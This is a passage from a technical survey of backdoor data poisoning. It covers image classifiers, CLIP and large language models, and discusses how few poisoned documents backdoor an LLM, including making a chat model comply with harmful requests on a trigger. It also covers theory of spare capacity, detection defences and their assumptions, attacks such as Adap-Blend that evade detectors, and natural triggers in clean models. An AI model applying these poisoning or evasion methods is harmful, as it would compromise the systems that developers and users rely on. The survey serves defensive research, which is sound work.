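The method also worked with fewer poisoned examples in one test. With 1% of a sentence-pair dataset poisoned, filtering by word scores cut the success rate of the sentence structure attack from 87.1% to 4.4%, while two rival defences that examine the network's internal representations left it above 83%. On film reviews poisoned at the same rate, the filter reduced the attack's success rate only from about 76% to 38%. In both cases it discarded roughly a fifth of the clean data.

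These experiments are good evidence that planted triggers leave the same statistical mark as other spurious correlations. How clear the mark is depends on the number of poisoned texts. With two equally common labels, a word that appears in $n$ texts can score at most $\sqrt{n}$. A trigger in 20% of the film reviews, about 13,500 texts, could score up to 116, but a trigger in 250 texts could score no more than 16, the same as "excellent" in the invented example.

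### Where triggers differ from typical shortcuts

In the bird photographs, most waterbirds are on water, and only the few on land contradict the spurious correlation. With a planted trigger, the examples that carry the correlation are rare, often 1% of the data or less, and no examples contradict it.

Ordinary testing fails differently for spurious correlations and backdoors. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut scores higher than it should. The paper mentions a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers. A developer could discover this with existing data by comparing the model's accuracy across hospitals and markers. Comparing groups of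 test images won't expose the red square, because none of the images contains it.

An attacker would want the trigger to be absent from ordinary data to avoid discovery. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this absence also makes the attack more effective. The paper studies triggers that shift every input by the same amount in the same direction, as when a patch brightens certain pixels. For a shift of a given size, the best direction is the one in which ordinary data become rare fastest. If ordinary data do not vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift in that direction can be enough for the attack to succeed, because there are no ordinary examples there for the model to get wrong.

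Finally, an attacker normally picks a trigger that is easy to add later. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, whereas someone photographing a duck usually can't choose the background. This difference is a matter of degree, because people can also exploit features that nobody planted. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, describe a face recognition dataset that contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. A classifier trained on it gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background. The correlation was rare and accidental, but anyone with a pink wall could have exploited it.

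### How few examples are enough

Yang and colleagues wanted to know how rare a spurious correlation can be before a network stops learning it. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one target class, left the labels unchanged, and trained networks on three standard image datasets, each with at least 50,000 images. This is in effect a clean-label attack, although they were studying accidental correlations. They then counted the test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of the target class by more than a threshold, which was 0.1 for datasets with ten classes.

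When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image, one to three training examples were enough to raise this count significantly. Small patterns generally had less effect. On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% however many training examples had the pattern, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the effect.

A rise of 0.1 in a probability is a long way from a backdoor that works 90% of the time. When Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on test images with the pattern instead, they saw the further drop begin at around 10 to 100 examples. (Strong patterns lowered accuracy somewhat even in networks that had never seen them in training.)

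They also tested natural features by removing all photographs in one setting, such as autumn, from a large collection, then putting back a few pictures of a single class in that setting, such as airplanes in autumn. Then they counted how many autumn pictures of other things the network misclassified as airplanes. Ten such training examples made a significant difference in five of nine trials. The network can therefore learn natural correlations at this rate too, though apparently less reliably than artificial ones.

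For large language models, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable values) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each contained a piece of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

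The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and still learned the backdoor about equally well, so clean text evidently does little to weaken the effect of the poisoned documents.

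Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that the trigger made it switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the success rate.

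The number 250 applies only to one simple behaviour and to models of up to 13 billion parameters, and more complicated behaviours may need more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. But an attacker who can place a few hundred documents online need not worry much about how many other documents a developer collects.

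### Why spare capacity allows a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a mathematical account of when a model can learn a trigger without losing accuracy. They consider tasks with two classes. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, $h^*$ the correct classifier, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of ordinary inputs. Suppose there are $k$ separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ from $\{-1, +1\}$, some classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

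$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ of extra sets of inputs to which a classifier can give arbitrary labels while still classifying ordinary data correctly.

Suppose a spam filter has two inputs. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ for a normal email and $-1$ for spam, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the email contains a certain odd character and 0 otherwise. No ordinary email contains the character. The filter computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and lets the email through if the result is positive.

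With the weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, the filter is always right. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, it is still right on every ordinary email, since $x_2$ is 0 for all of them, but spam with the odd character now scores $-1 + 2 = +1$ and passes. Ordinary emails don't constrain $w_2$, so an attacker can set it with a few poisoned emails. A filter that used only $x_1$ couldn't have this backdoor, because it would have no $w_2$ to set.

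The same thing happens in larger linear classifiers. Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier with $d$ inputs has a memorization capacity of at least $d - s$ if ordinary data vary in only $s$ directions. With enough unused directions, the attacker doesn't need to know what the data look like, because a randomly chosen direction will usually work. They also give a class of linear problems in which ordinary data fill the whole input space and the capacity is zero.

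Manoj and Blum prove that an attack is possible in their setting if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. If one classifier can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, training that finds a classifier with no errors will learn both. The number of poisoned examples that suffices does not depend on the number of clean ones, which agrees with what Souly and colleagues later found. But it does depend on the complexity of $\mathcal{H}$, so the theorem doesn't explain why the number stayed about the same as the language models grew. Manoj and Blum note that arguments of this type do not explain how neural networks generalise.

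The definition also shows how backdoors differ from spurious correlations. The classifier must agree with $h^*$ on ordinary data with probability 1, so it can mislabel only inputs that practically never occur. The red square satisfies this condition, but a water background does not, because landbirds sometimes stand in front of water and a model that relies on the background will mislabel them. Semantic backdoors, such as the one triggered by green cars, fall outside the definition for the same reason.

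Manoj and Blum also ask whether a defender must find the poisoned examples or can instead train a model that they don't affect. They measure a classifier by its robust loss, which is its error rate when each input carries whichever permitted trigger does the most damage. They find that the two tasks are nearly equivalent. If a defender can remove enough poisoned examples, minimising the robust loss on the rest produces a classifier that no permitted trigger can fool. Conversely, any method that reliably learns such a classifier from poisoned data can be turned into a method for filtering the data. Roughly speaking, the classifier's predictions will differ from the false labels, so the defender can use those differences to find the poisoned examples.

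The assumptions are strong. The defender must know which kinds of trigger the attacker might use, and poisoned examples may make up at most a third of the data for one direction of the proof and a sixth for the other. Minimising the robust loss may also take far too much computation. The attack in this framework always uses false labels. An accidental correlation with correct labels produces no contradiction that would reveal it, so the result doesn't apply to the correlation between grass and cows.

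### Which remedies carry over

Liu and colleagues suggest that methods for spurious correlations could help with backdoors, and vice versa, but note that few researchers have tried this. The word scores of He and colleagues are one success. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses one correction method for both problems, but still distinguishes bias inherent in the data from deliberate poisoning.

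Methods that need group labels are the clearest failure. A popular one, Group DRO, sorts the training examples by label and spurious feature, for instance into landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. It then minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{g} \ \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{n_g} L\big(F_\Theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. This makes the model work on the landbirds in front of water, which it would otherwise neglect.

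Group DRO could reinforce the red-square backdoor. The group "frog with a square" is empty because the frogs with squares are labeled "airplane". They are in the group "airplane with a square", and if that group has the highest loss, Group DRO will train the model to call them airplanes. To define the groups, the defender would also need to know which images contain the square, and could then delete those images instead.

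Even for ordinary spurious correlations, group labels are hard to get. Four of the five correction methods that Delzer and Bender compared need them. They tried generating the labels automatically, but the tool worked poorly when one group was very small. Small groups also left too few examples for checking which settings worked well. The one method that needs no group labels did best most consistently. It adds training images altered just enough to change the model's answer. This might help against backdoors, since the smallest change that makes a backdoored model answer "airplane" may resemble the trigger.

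Some methods use how easily a model learns each example instead of group labels. Liu and colleagues' Just Train Twice trains a simple model first, then gives more weight to the examples that model got wrong. In the bird example, most of these break the correlation, but with a backdoor they could be the poisoned examples. Wu and colleagues found that networks learn small corner patches more slowly than clean images, so the first model might well get the poisoned examples wrong, and the extra weight would strengthen the attack.

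Backdoor defences often use the same information in the opposite way. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, which sets aside the examples whose loss falls unusually fast early in training and later makes the model unlearn them. This suits a trigger that is easy to learn, but using it against the water background would make the model unlearn most of the waterbirds.

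General measures against overfitting transfer better because they don't require anyone to identify the feature. Yang and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images reduced the influence of rare patterns, as did weight decay, which penalises large weights. With the right settings, accuracy fell only slightly. No method removed the effect completely, and two techniques for making a trained model forget particular examples did not help.

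Deleting the responsible examples is usually a good remedy for a backdoor but a poor one for a common shortcut. Deleting the 500 images with red squares removes only 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, while deleting every waterbird on water would leave hardly any waterbirds. But the defender may have to find most of the poisoned examples. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, an attack with 100 documents failed, so a defender facing 250 would have to find at least 150 of them. If the attacker had planted 5,000, the defender would have to find 98% of them to get down to 100.

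## Can poisoned training data be told apart from natural data?

A developer who still has the training data can search it for poisoned examples and delete them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can identify these examples without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just another feature of the data, like fur or a blue sky.

### Hats and tennis balls

Many detectors treat poisoned examples as outliers. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how to learn from data when an adversary has replaced a small part of it. Its guarantees depend on knowing how the clean data are distributed. Wang and colleagues, for instance, assume in their theory of triggers that clean examples get steadily rarer with distance from their class average, as in a bell curve. If that holds, an example very far from the average is suspicious. But nobody has a comparable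 description of how photographs are distributed, and large collections contain many unusual but clean pictures.

In the first of two examples, Khaddaj and colleagues generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cats in ImageNet, without changing any labels. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures of other things as "cat" when they added a hat, so the hat was a working trigger, planted deliberately. But every altered picture was still correctly labeled, and hats are common in photographs. A detector therefore needs some basis for flagging the hats but not natural features that also predict "cat", such as whiskers.

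In the second example, the tennis ball described earlier, nobody tampers with the training data. Most pictures in ImageNet's tennis ball class contain a small yellow ball, and Khaddaj and colleagues found that even a plain yellow circle works as the trigger. The tennis ball pictures are responsible for this trigger, so a detector that removed them would delete a class that the developer wants the model to know.

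This is not an impossibility theorem. The argument rests on the two examples and on the lack of a good statistical model of natural images. The hat example does suggest a stricter argument, though, like the earlier one about the two companies with mislabelled green cars. If an attacker's pictures of cats in hats are identical to an honest photographer's, a detector that sees only the dataset can't tell which of them contributed the pictures. (The pasted hats were cruder than real photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues call the results "at least somewhat realistic" and suggest that careful editing or an image generator could hide the change.)

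Even the stricter argument shows only that some attacks are undetectable from the data alone. The red square isn't one of them, because it is so unlikely to have appeared by accident. Relying on this requires an assumption about natural images, so the conclusion of Khaddaj and colleagues still holds, but the assumption is very safe. Detection requires stronger assumptions the more closely the attacker imitates something that could have happened by accident.

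Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) later proved a limit on detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They consider detectors that have the training set and the true distribution of clean data but almost no information about the attack. Unless the number of possible examples is very small, every such detector does badly on some combination of clean data and attack. This is also a worst-case result, and they say detection can still work in specific scenarios.

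### Four assumptions behind existing defences

Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by the assumptions behind them. Many depend on poisoned and clean examples being far apart in the network's latent space, where each image is represented by the numbers a late layer computes for it. Spectral Signatures, a method from 2018, takes all the images with one label, finds the direction in which their latent representations vary most, and removes the images furthest out along it. If a class contains 4,950 unaltered airplanes and about 450 frogs, trucks and horses with red squares, that direction may well separate the two groups, but it could also separate airplanes in the sky from airplanes on the ground. An attacker who knows about the defence can also make the separation between poisoned and clean images disappear. The Adap-Blend attack does this by using a weaker trigger in training than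 at test time and giving some of the triggered images their correct labels.

Other defences assume that the trigger is small or simple. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, searches a finished model for a small change to the input that forces one answer. A pasted hat hardly looks out of place, but it can escape this search because it is large. A related method assumes that the trigger is simple enough to survive crude processing. It multiplies an image's pixel values by each whole number from 2 to 12 and flags the image if the model's answer hardly changes. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* that this test misses some poisoned images and flags some clean ones. Some triggers vanished when the brightened pixels reached their maximum value, while some clean images kept their label because the main object was dark and kept its shape. They instead find the part of each image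 that determines the model's answer and apply the test only to that part.

A defence can also assume that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean images. Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), from 2021, uses this assumption to separate training examples that improve the model's accuracy on one another from those that don't. Frogs labelled "airplane" fit the assumption because they don't help a model recognise airplanes. In a clean-label attack, however, an airplane with a red square is still a useful picture of an airplane, so a detector may miss it. Accidentally mislabelled images don't improve accuracy, so a detector may take them for poison.

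The remaining assumption is that every feature a model needs appears in more clean training examples than the attacker can alter. Deep Partition Aggregation relies on this. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote. If the attacker only adds images, each one affects a single classifier, so the attacker can't have changed the result if the winning class leads by more than twice the number of added images. This guarantee is proven and doesn't require finding any poisoned examples. But guaranteeing protection against 500 of them requires more than 1,000 classifiers, which on CIFAR-10 leaves about 50 training images for each. Many useful features are rare, such as the look of an uncommon dog breed, and most of the classifiers would have no examples of them to train on. In practice, the method can't remain accurate while guaranteeing protection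 against more than a small number of poisoned examples.

### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger has the strongest effect on the model among features with the same number of training examples.

A feature $\phi$ is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square" or "shows cat ears". Its support $\Phi(S)$ is the set of training examples that have the property. Imagine training many models on random subsets $S'$ of the training set, then picking out the models whose subset happened to contain exactly $k$ examples with the feature. The output function is their average output on other examples with the feature:

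$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z; S') \,\big|\, |\Phi(S')| = k,\ z \notin S'\big] \Big]$$

Here $f(z;S')$ is the model's raw score for the label attached to $z$, minus its highest score for any other label. For a frog with a red square and the label "airplane", a high value means that the backdoor works. The condition $z \notin S'$ excludes models that could simply have memorised that frog. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

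$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A model quickly gets better at recognising a rare dog breed as pictures of that breed are added, so the breed is a strong feature. One more picture with grass in it makes little difference.

The argument for the assumption is that a successful attack needs a strong trigger. A model trained without any of the $p$ poisoned examples should rarely respond to the trigger, so $g(0)$ is low. For the attack to succeed, a model trained on all of them must respond, so $g(p)$ is high and $g$ has to rise steeply somewhere in between. But this doesn't show where $g$ rises steeply, or rule out a natural feature whose $g$ rises more steeply.

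To measure the strength of a feature directly, a defender would need to know which examples have it, and for the trigger that is exactly what the defender wants to find out. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels, which predict a model's output on $z$ from the list of training examples it used:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(z;S')\big] \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_z[i]$$

The weight $w_z[i]$ estimates how much including example $i$ raises or lowers the output on $z$. For CIFAR-10 this gives a table of 50,000 by 50,000 weights. The strength of any feature with $p$ examples out of $n$ is then approximately

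$$\frac{1}{p} \sum_{z \in \Phi(S)} \left( \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i \in \Phi(S)} w_z[i] \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p} \sum_{i \notin \Phi(S)} w_z[i] \right)$$

The random subsets all have the same size, so including one more image with the feature means including one fewer without it. The formula therefore subtracts the average effect of the other images from the average effect of the group's images on one another. For example, training on a truck with a red square and the label "airplane" makes a model more likely to call a frog with a red square an airplane, while training on an ordinary picture of a frog, if anything, makes this less likely.

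The defender can now look for the group of images that support one another most. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group consists of exactly the poisoned images if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the datamodels are accurate enough. But finding the group exactly is impractical because the defender doesn't know $p$ and the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A commercial solver needed several days for a single case.

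They therefore use a shortcut that the proof does not cover. The algorithm starts from a random group and keeps swapping a member for a non-member as long as the swap improves the total. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes between 10 and 5,120. Images that are in many of the final groups get a high score, and the defender deletes the highest-scoring 10% of the training set.

### What happened on CIFAR-10

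Khaddaj and colleagues tested this in eight settings. For each one, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. In setting 1, which used wrong labels and a poisoning rate of 1.5%, a network without a defence classified 86.64% of ordinary test images correctly but only 19.90% of triggered ones. After the deletion and retraining, accuracy was nearly the same on triggered images (85.06%) and ordinary images (85.05%).

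The table gives the attack success rate in all eight settings. "Distorted" means that the attacker also altered the poisoned images to make the objects in them harder for a model to recognise.

| Setting | Labels of poisoned images | Poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2 | Wrong | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
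| 3 | Wrong | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 4 | Wrong | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 5 | Correct, distorted | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 6 | Correct, distorted | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 7 | Correct | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 8 | Correct | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

ISPL did slightly better than the new method in the first six settings and left the network with higher clean accuracy in all eight. The new method was clearly ahead only in settings 7 and 8, where the poisoned images were ordinary, correctly labelled pictures with a trigger added. ISPL relies on the assumption that poisoned images don't help clean accuracy, but these probably did. Spectral Signatures largely failed in three of the four settings with wrong labels, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it.

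A defence can repair a model even if it is poor at identifying poisoned images. In setting 1, 750 of the 50,000 images were poisoned and the defence deleted 5,000, so at least 85% of the deleted images were clean. In setting 3, a randomly chosen poisoned image scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 74.4% of the time (this figure is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%). Still, the deletion removed enough of the poison to stop the attack. A high score is therefore weak evidence that someone tampered with a particular image. The procedure also can't show whether there was an attack at all, because it deletes a tenth of any dataset, including an untouched one. Pichler and colleagues criticise the field for a similar gap, observing that almost all studies test their defences only on backdoored models and don't report how often the defence flags a clean one.

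The strongest-feature assumption can fail, as it did in setting 2. To check the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues, who knew which images were poisoned, estimated the trigger's effect on every training image and measured how well these estimates separated the poisoned images from the clean ones. The AUROC was at least 97% in seven settings but only 60.9% in setting 2.

The cause was saturation. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the training set contained 2,500 poisoned images, so a random half contained about 1,250. That was enough for the networks to learn the trigger completely, and one more poisoned example changed nothing. The output function was high but flat, which made the strength practically zero. Khaddaj and colleagues then trained the networks on a random 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned images each. An additional poisoned example now made a difference, and the AUROC rose to 99.34%.

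A real defender would find this harder to fix, because calculating either AUROC requires knowing which images are poisoned. The poisoning rate alone doesn't determine the right subset size either, since random halves worked well (97.7%) in Setting 4, which had the same rate but a different trigger. The defender would have to try several sizes and train another large batch of networks for each.

### When a natural feature is stronger

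The method would flag the wrong images if a dataset contained a natural feature stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that such a feature would itself make a more effective trigger. There would then be no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's trigger first.

This reply is reasonable if the aim is a model that nobody can manipulate. But it in effect defines a backdoor by the model's behaviour, and it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data. Deleting a strong natural feature can also make the model less accurate. Khaddaj and colleagues give rare dog breeds as an example of a strong feature, and a model trained without pictures of a rare breed would not recognise it.

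The reply also equates the strongest feature with the most effective trigger. Setting 2 contradicts this, because the trigger there worked 96.4% of the time but had a measured strength close to zero. A less effective natural feature could easily have had a higher measured strength.

Natural features of this kind may be fairly common. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance. The remaining patterns changed models' answers predictably across different network architectures, which suggests that the cause is in the data rather than in any one model. Much like Khaddaj and colleagues, they recommend that dataset auditors treat such patterns as possible points of attack.

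### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors also make assumptions, and several use a few trusted examples instead of a general description of natural images. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer has about 30 trusted images per class, that the attack has a single target class, and that the trigger shifts the latent representations of poisoned images in a common direction. The method approximates each suspect image by a weighted average of the trusted images with the same label, then subtracts that average and keeps the remainder. Hundreds of images with red squares should leave similar remainders, unlike an airplane with unusual wings, whose remainder is distinctive. The method looks for a class whose shared remainder is much larger than is typical for the other classes, and flags the images in that class that lie far enough along the shared direction.

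On each of three image datasets, this method found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. That is a strong result, although the main comparison included only attacks that worked more than 80% of the time. A 2% false positive rate is also less impressive when poison is rare, since with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 it would mean flagging 990 clean ones. The paper acknowledges that harmless variation can also produce a shared shift, and the method relies on the poisoned class standing out from the rest. But a class would presumably also stand out if an honest contributor's photographs all had a watermark that the trusted images lacked.

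*SAGE* requires more help, because its defender needs a small set of training examples that someone has independently verified as clean or poisoned. A developer with verified poisoned examples already knows there was an attack and only needs to find the remaining poisoned examples. *TraceGuard* (2026), which uses relationships between examples to filter image-text pairs, is closer to the strongest-feature assumption. It predicts that the more effective an attack is, the more clearly poisoned examples will separate from clean ones. It tests this by weakening each poisoned example while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. *RPP* (2026) points out the usually unstated assumption that all classes have about the same number of examples, which is rarely true outside benchmarks.

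Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied CLIP, a type of model that learns from images with captions. An attacker can plant a trigger in CLIP by poisoning just 0.01% of the pairs. The detector assumes that poisoned images are local outliers, meaning that they are further from their nearest neighbours in latent space than those neighbours are from their own. One version of the score for an image $q$ is

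$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $NN_k(q)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$ and $d_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The detector compares images in random batches of 1,024. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch seldom contains two poisoned images, so a poisoned image has only clean neighbours and they are far away.

With one common image network, this score had an AUROC of 99.86% when the trigger was a patch and 97.1% for a clean-label attack. With another network, the AUROC for the clean-label attack dropped to about 71%, but that attack succeeded only 19% of the time.

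Huang and colleagues then applied a closely related score to CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images, without adding any poison. When they checked the highest-ranked images by hand, some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". Others were similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, which appeared 798 times, or in about 0.03% of the data. That is three times the share that a planted patch needs. The team reconstructed a birthday cake trigger from their own CLIP model, and it worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. A trigger reconstructed from a publicly released model, trained on a larger collection, worked on 98.92%.

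They plausibly call this an unintentional backdoor. But they found it with the same kind of score used to find planted triggers, and that score would probably have been about the same if someone had added the 798 cakes on purpose.

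## Do models trained on clean data have backdoors?

A search of the training data revealed the birthday cake trigger. An attacker who has only the finished model can instead search for a change to the input that controls the model's answers. Such searches often succeed on models that nobody has tampered with. Whether such a change counts as a backdoor or an ordinary adversarial example depends on what it does and how many inputs it works on.

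### From one image to every image

An attacker normally makes an adversarial example for a single input. Given one photograph $x$ of a frog, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta_x$ such that

$$F(x + \delta_x) \neq \text{frog}$$

The same change may do nothing to the next photograph, for which the attacker has to search again.

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change $\delta$ that works on most images:

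$$F(x + \delta) \neq F(x) \ \text{ for most } x, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

An attacker can compute a universal adversarial perturbation once and then add it to any input. In its usual form, though, it only causes the model to make errors, and the wrong answers can belong to any class.

A universal patch replaces a few pixels completely and sends most images to one chosen class $y_t$:

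$$F\big((1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta\big) = y_t \ \text{ for most } x$$

Here $m$ is a mask, equal to 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The red square from the CIFAR-10 example also fits this formula, with "airplane" as $y_t$. But the attacker chose the square before training, whereas a universal patch is computed afterwards to suit the finished model.

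A universal patch can therefore meet the behavioural definition of Tao and colleagues. They found a small patch that does so on a clean PyTorch classifier, where it works on nearly 94% of photographs. An ordinary adversarial example doesn't meet the definition, because the change is different for each image. A universal perturbation also fails to meet it if the errors it causes are scattered over many classes.

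### A search through 54 downloaded models

To find out how common such triggers are, Tao and colleagues downloaded 54 normally trained models: 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 14 language models. They took 20 known kinds of backdoor attack, 11 for images and 9 for text, and searched the clean models for triggers of the same kinds. For images, the search looks for a function $g$ that adds a trigger and minimises

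$$\mathbb{E}\left[ L\big(F(g(x)), y_t\big) + \lambda k \left( \frac{d(g(x), x)}{\beta} \right)^{b} \right]$$

The first term is small when the model gives triggered images the target label. In the second term, $d$ measures how much the trigger changes the image, $\beta$ is the largest change allowed, and $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$ are constants that make the penalty rise steeply near that limit. For most attacks, the team searched for triggers using only 100 images on CIFAR-10 and 300 on ImageNet, and measured the success rate on the full test set. They accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than the corresponding planted trigger.

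They found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model. In the same models, three existing scanners built to find planted triggers found 24, 53 and 65 triggers, all of them patches. The table gives average success rates for some of the image triggers on the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models.

| Kind of trigger | What it does to the image | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Replaces a small area | 88.3% |
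| Composite | Replaces half the image with part of another | 99.95% |
| Blend | Mixes a pattern into the whole image | 86.4% |
| Filter | Changes the colours and style, like an Instagram filter | 68.0% |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 31.5% |

The success rate of nearly 100% for composite triggers is weak evidence of backdoors. If half of a picture of a car now shows part of an airplane, "airplane" is a reasonable answer, and a person might give it too. Tao and colleagues aren't surprised by the result either, but they count these triggers because the change stays within the size limit, which is their practical substitute for asking people. The patches are much better evidence. Tao and colleagues conclude from WaNet's low success rate that this kind of backdoor doesn't arise naturally.

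Some of the other triggers are less uniform than the definition suggests. In a "dynamic" attack, the pattern and its position vary from image to image, and only the function that generates them stays the same. Tao and colleagues count that function as one trigger. This is a reasonable way to describe the planted attacks they are copying, but a flexible enough function could produce a separate adversarial example for every image. The difference between a backdoor and a set of adversarial examples would then depend mostly on how triggers are counted.

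All 14 language models tested had triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time. Adding the word "tomatoes" made one sentiment classifier misclassify 90% of the film reviews in two test sets.

The total of 315 depends on the search as well as on the models. Tao and colleagues tried a handful of target classes per model, and they would presumably have found more triggers with more classes or looser size limits. They also invented a kind of trigger that changes an image's frequency spectrum and looks a little like raindrops. It worked 89.4% of the time on average across the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

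### Why the counts differ so much

Two other counts come from TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA in which teams competed to tell poisoned models from clean ones. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) wrote that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the round 2 training set had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) counted only 2 clean models, out of 72 in the round 2 test set, that at least half the teams' detectors misclassified.

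| Source | Clean models | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 54 downloaded models | Triggers their search could find | 315, at least one per model |
| Liu and colleagues | 552 in the round 2 training set | Models with natural backdoors | Up to 40% |
| Reese and colleagues | 72 in the round 2 test set | Models that at least half the teams' detectors got wrong | 2, or 3% |

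The 40% probably comes from a scanner called ABS, which searches a model for small triggers. When Liu and colleagues limited the search to patches of up to 900 pixels, ABS flagged 218 of the 552 clean models, or 39.5%. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400. A low limit would make the scanner miss the larger planted triggers, because the polygons planted in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. The share of clean models with a natural backdoor therefore depends on the trigger size and success rate used to define one.

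The number of test images also matters. In round 4, the organisers supplied only 2 to 5 clean images, down from 10 to 20 in earlier rounds, and ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean models. Liu and colleagues point out that it is very easy to find a bogus trigger that works on so few images. Some of these triggers would presumably have failed on a larger set, and those would hardly count as backdoors on any definition.

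The count by Reese and colleagues measures something different, because a detector can find a working trigger in a clean model and still correctly call the model clean. Liu and colleagues reduced ABS's false alarms from 218 to 19 by checking whether each trigger used the features that normally distinguish the two classes. This check left the natural triggers in the models, and it made ABS miss some real backdoors it had previously detected. A detector can also be wrong about a model in which nobody has found a trigger, since some teams' detectors looked only for statistical oddities in the weights.

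In most of the first twelve rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half the detectors, counting only each team's best submission. Reese and colleagues call these models candidates for natural vulnerabilities, and say further work is needed to establish whether they have any. Their figure is therefore closer to an estimate of how often detectors misjudge clean models than of how common natural triggers are.

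### Are natural triggers as strong as planted ones?

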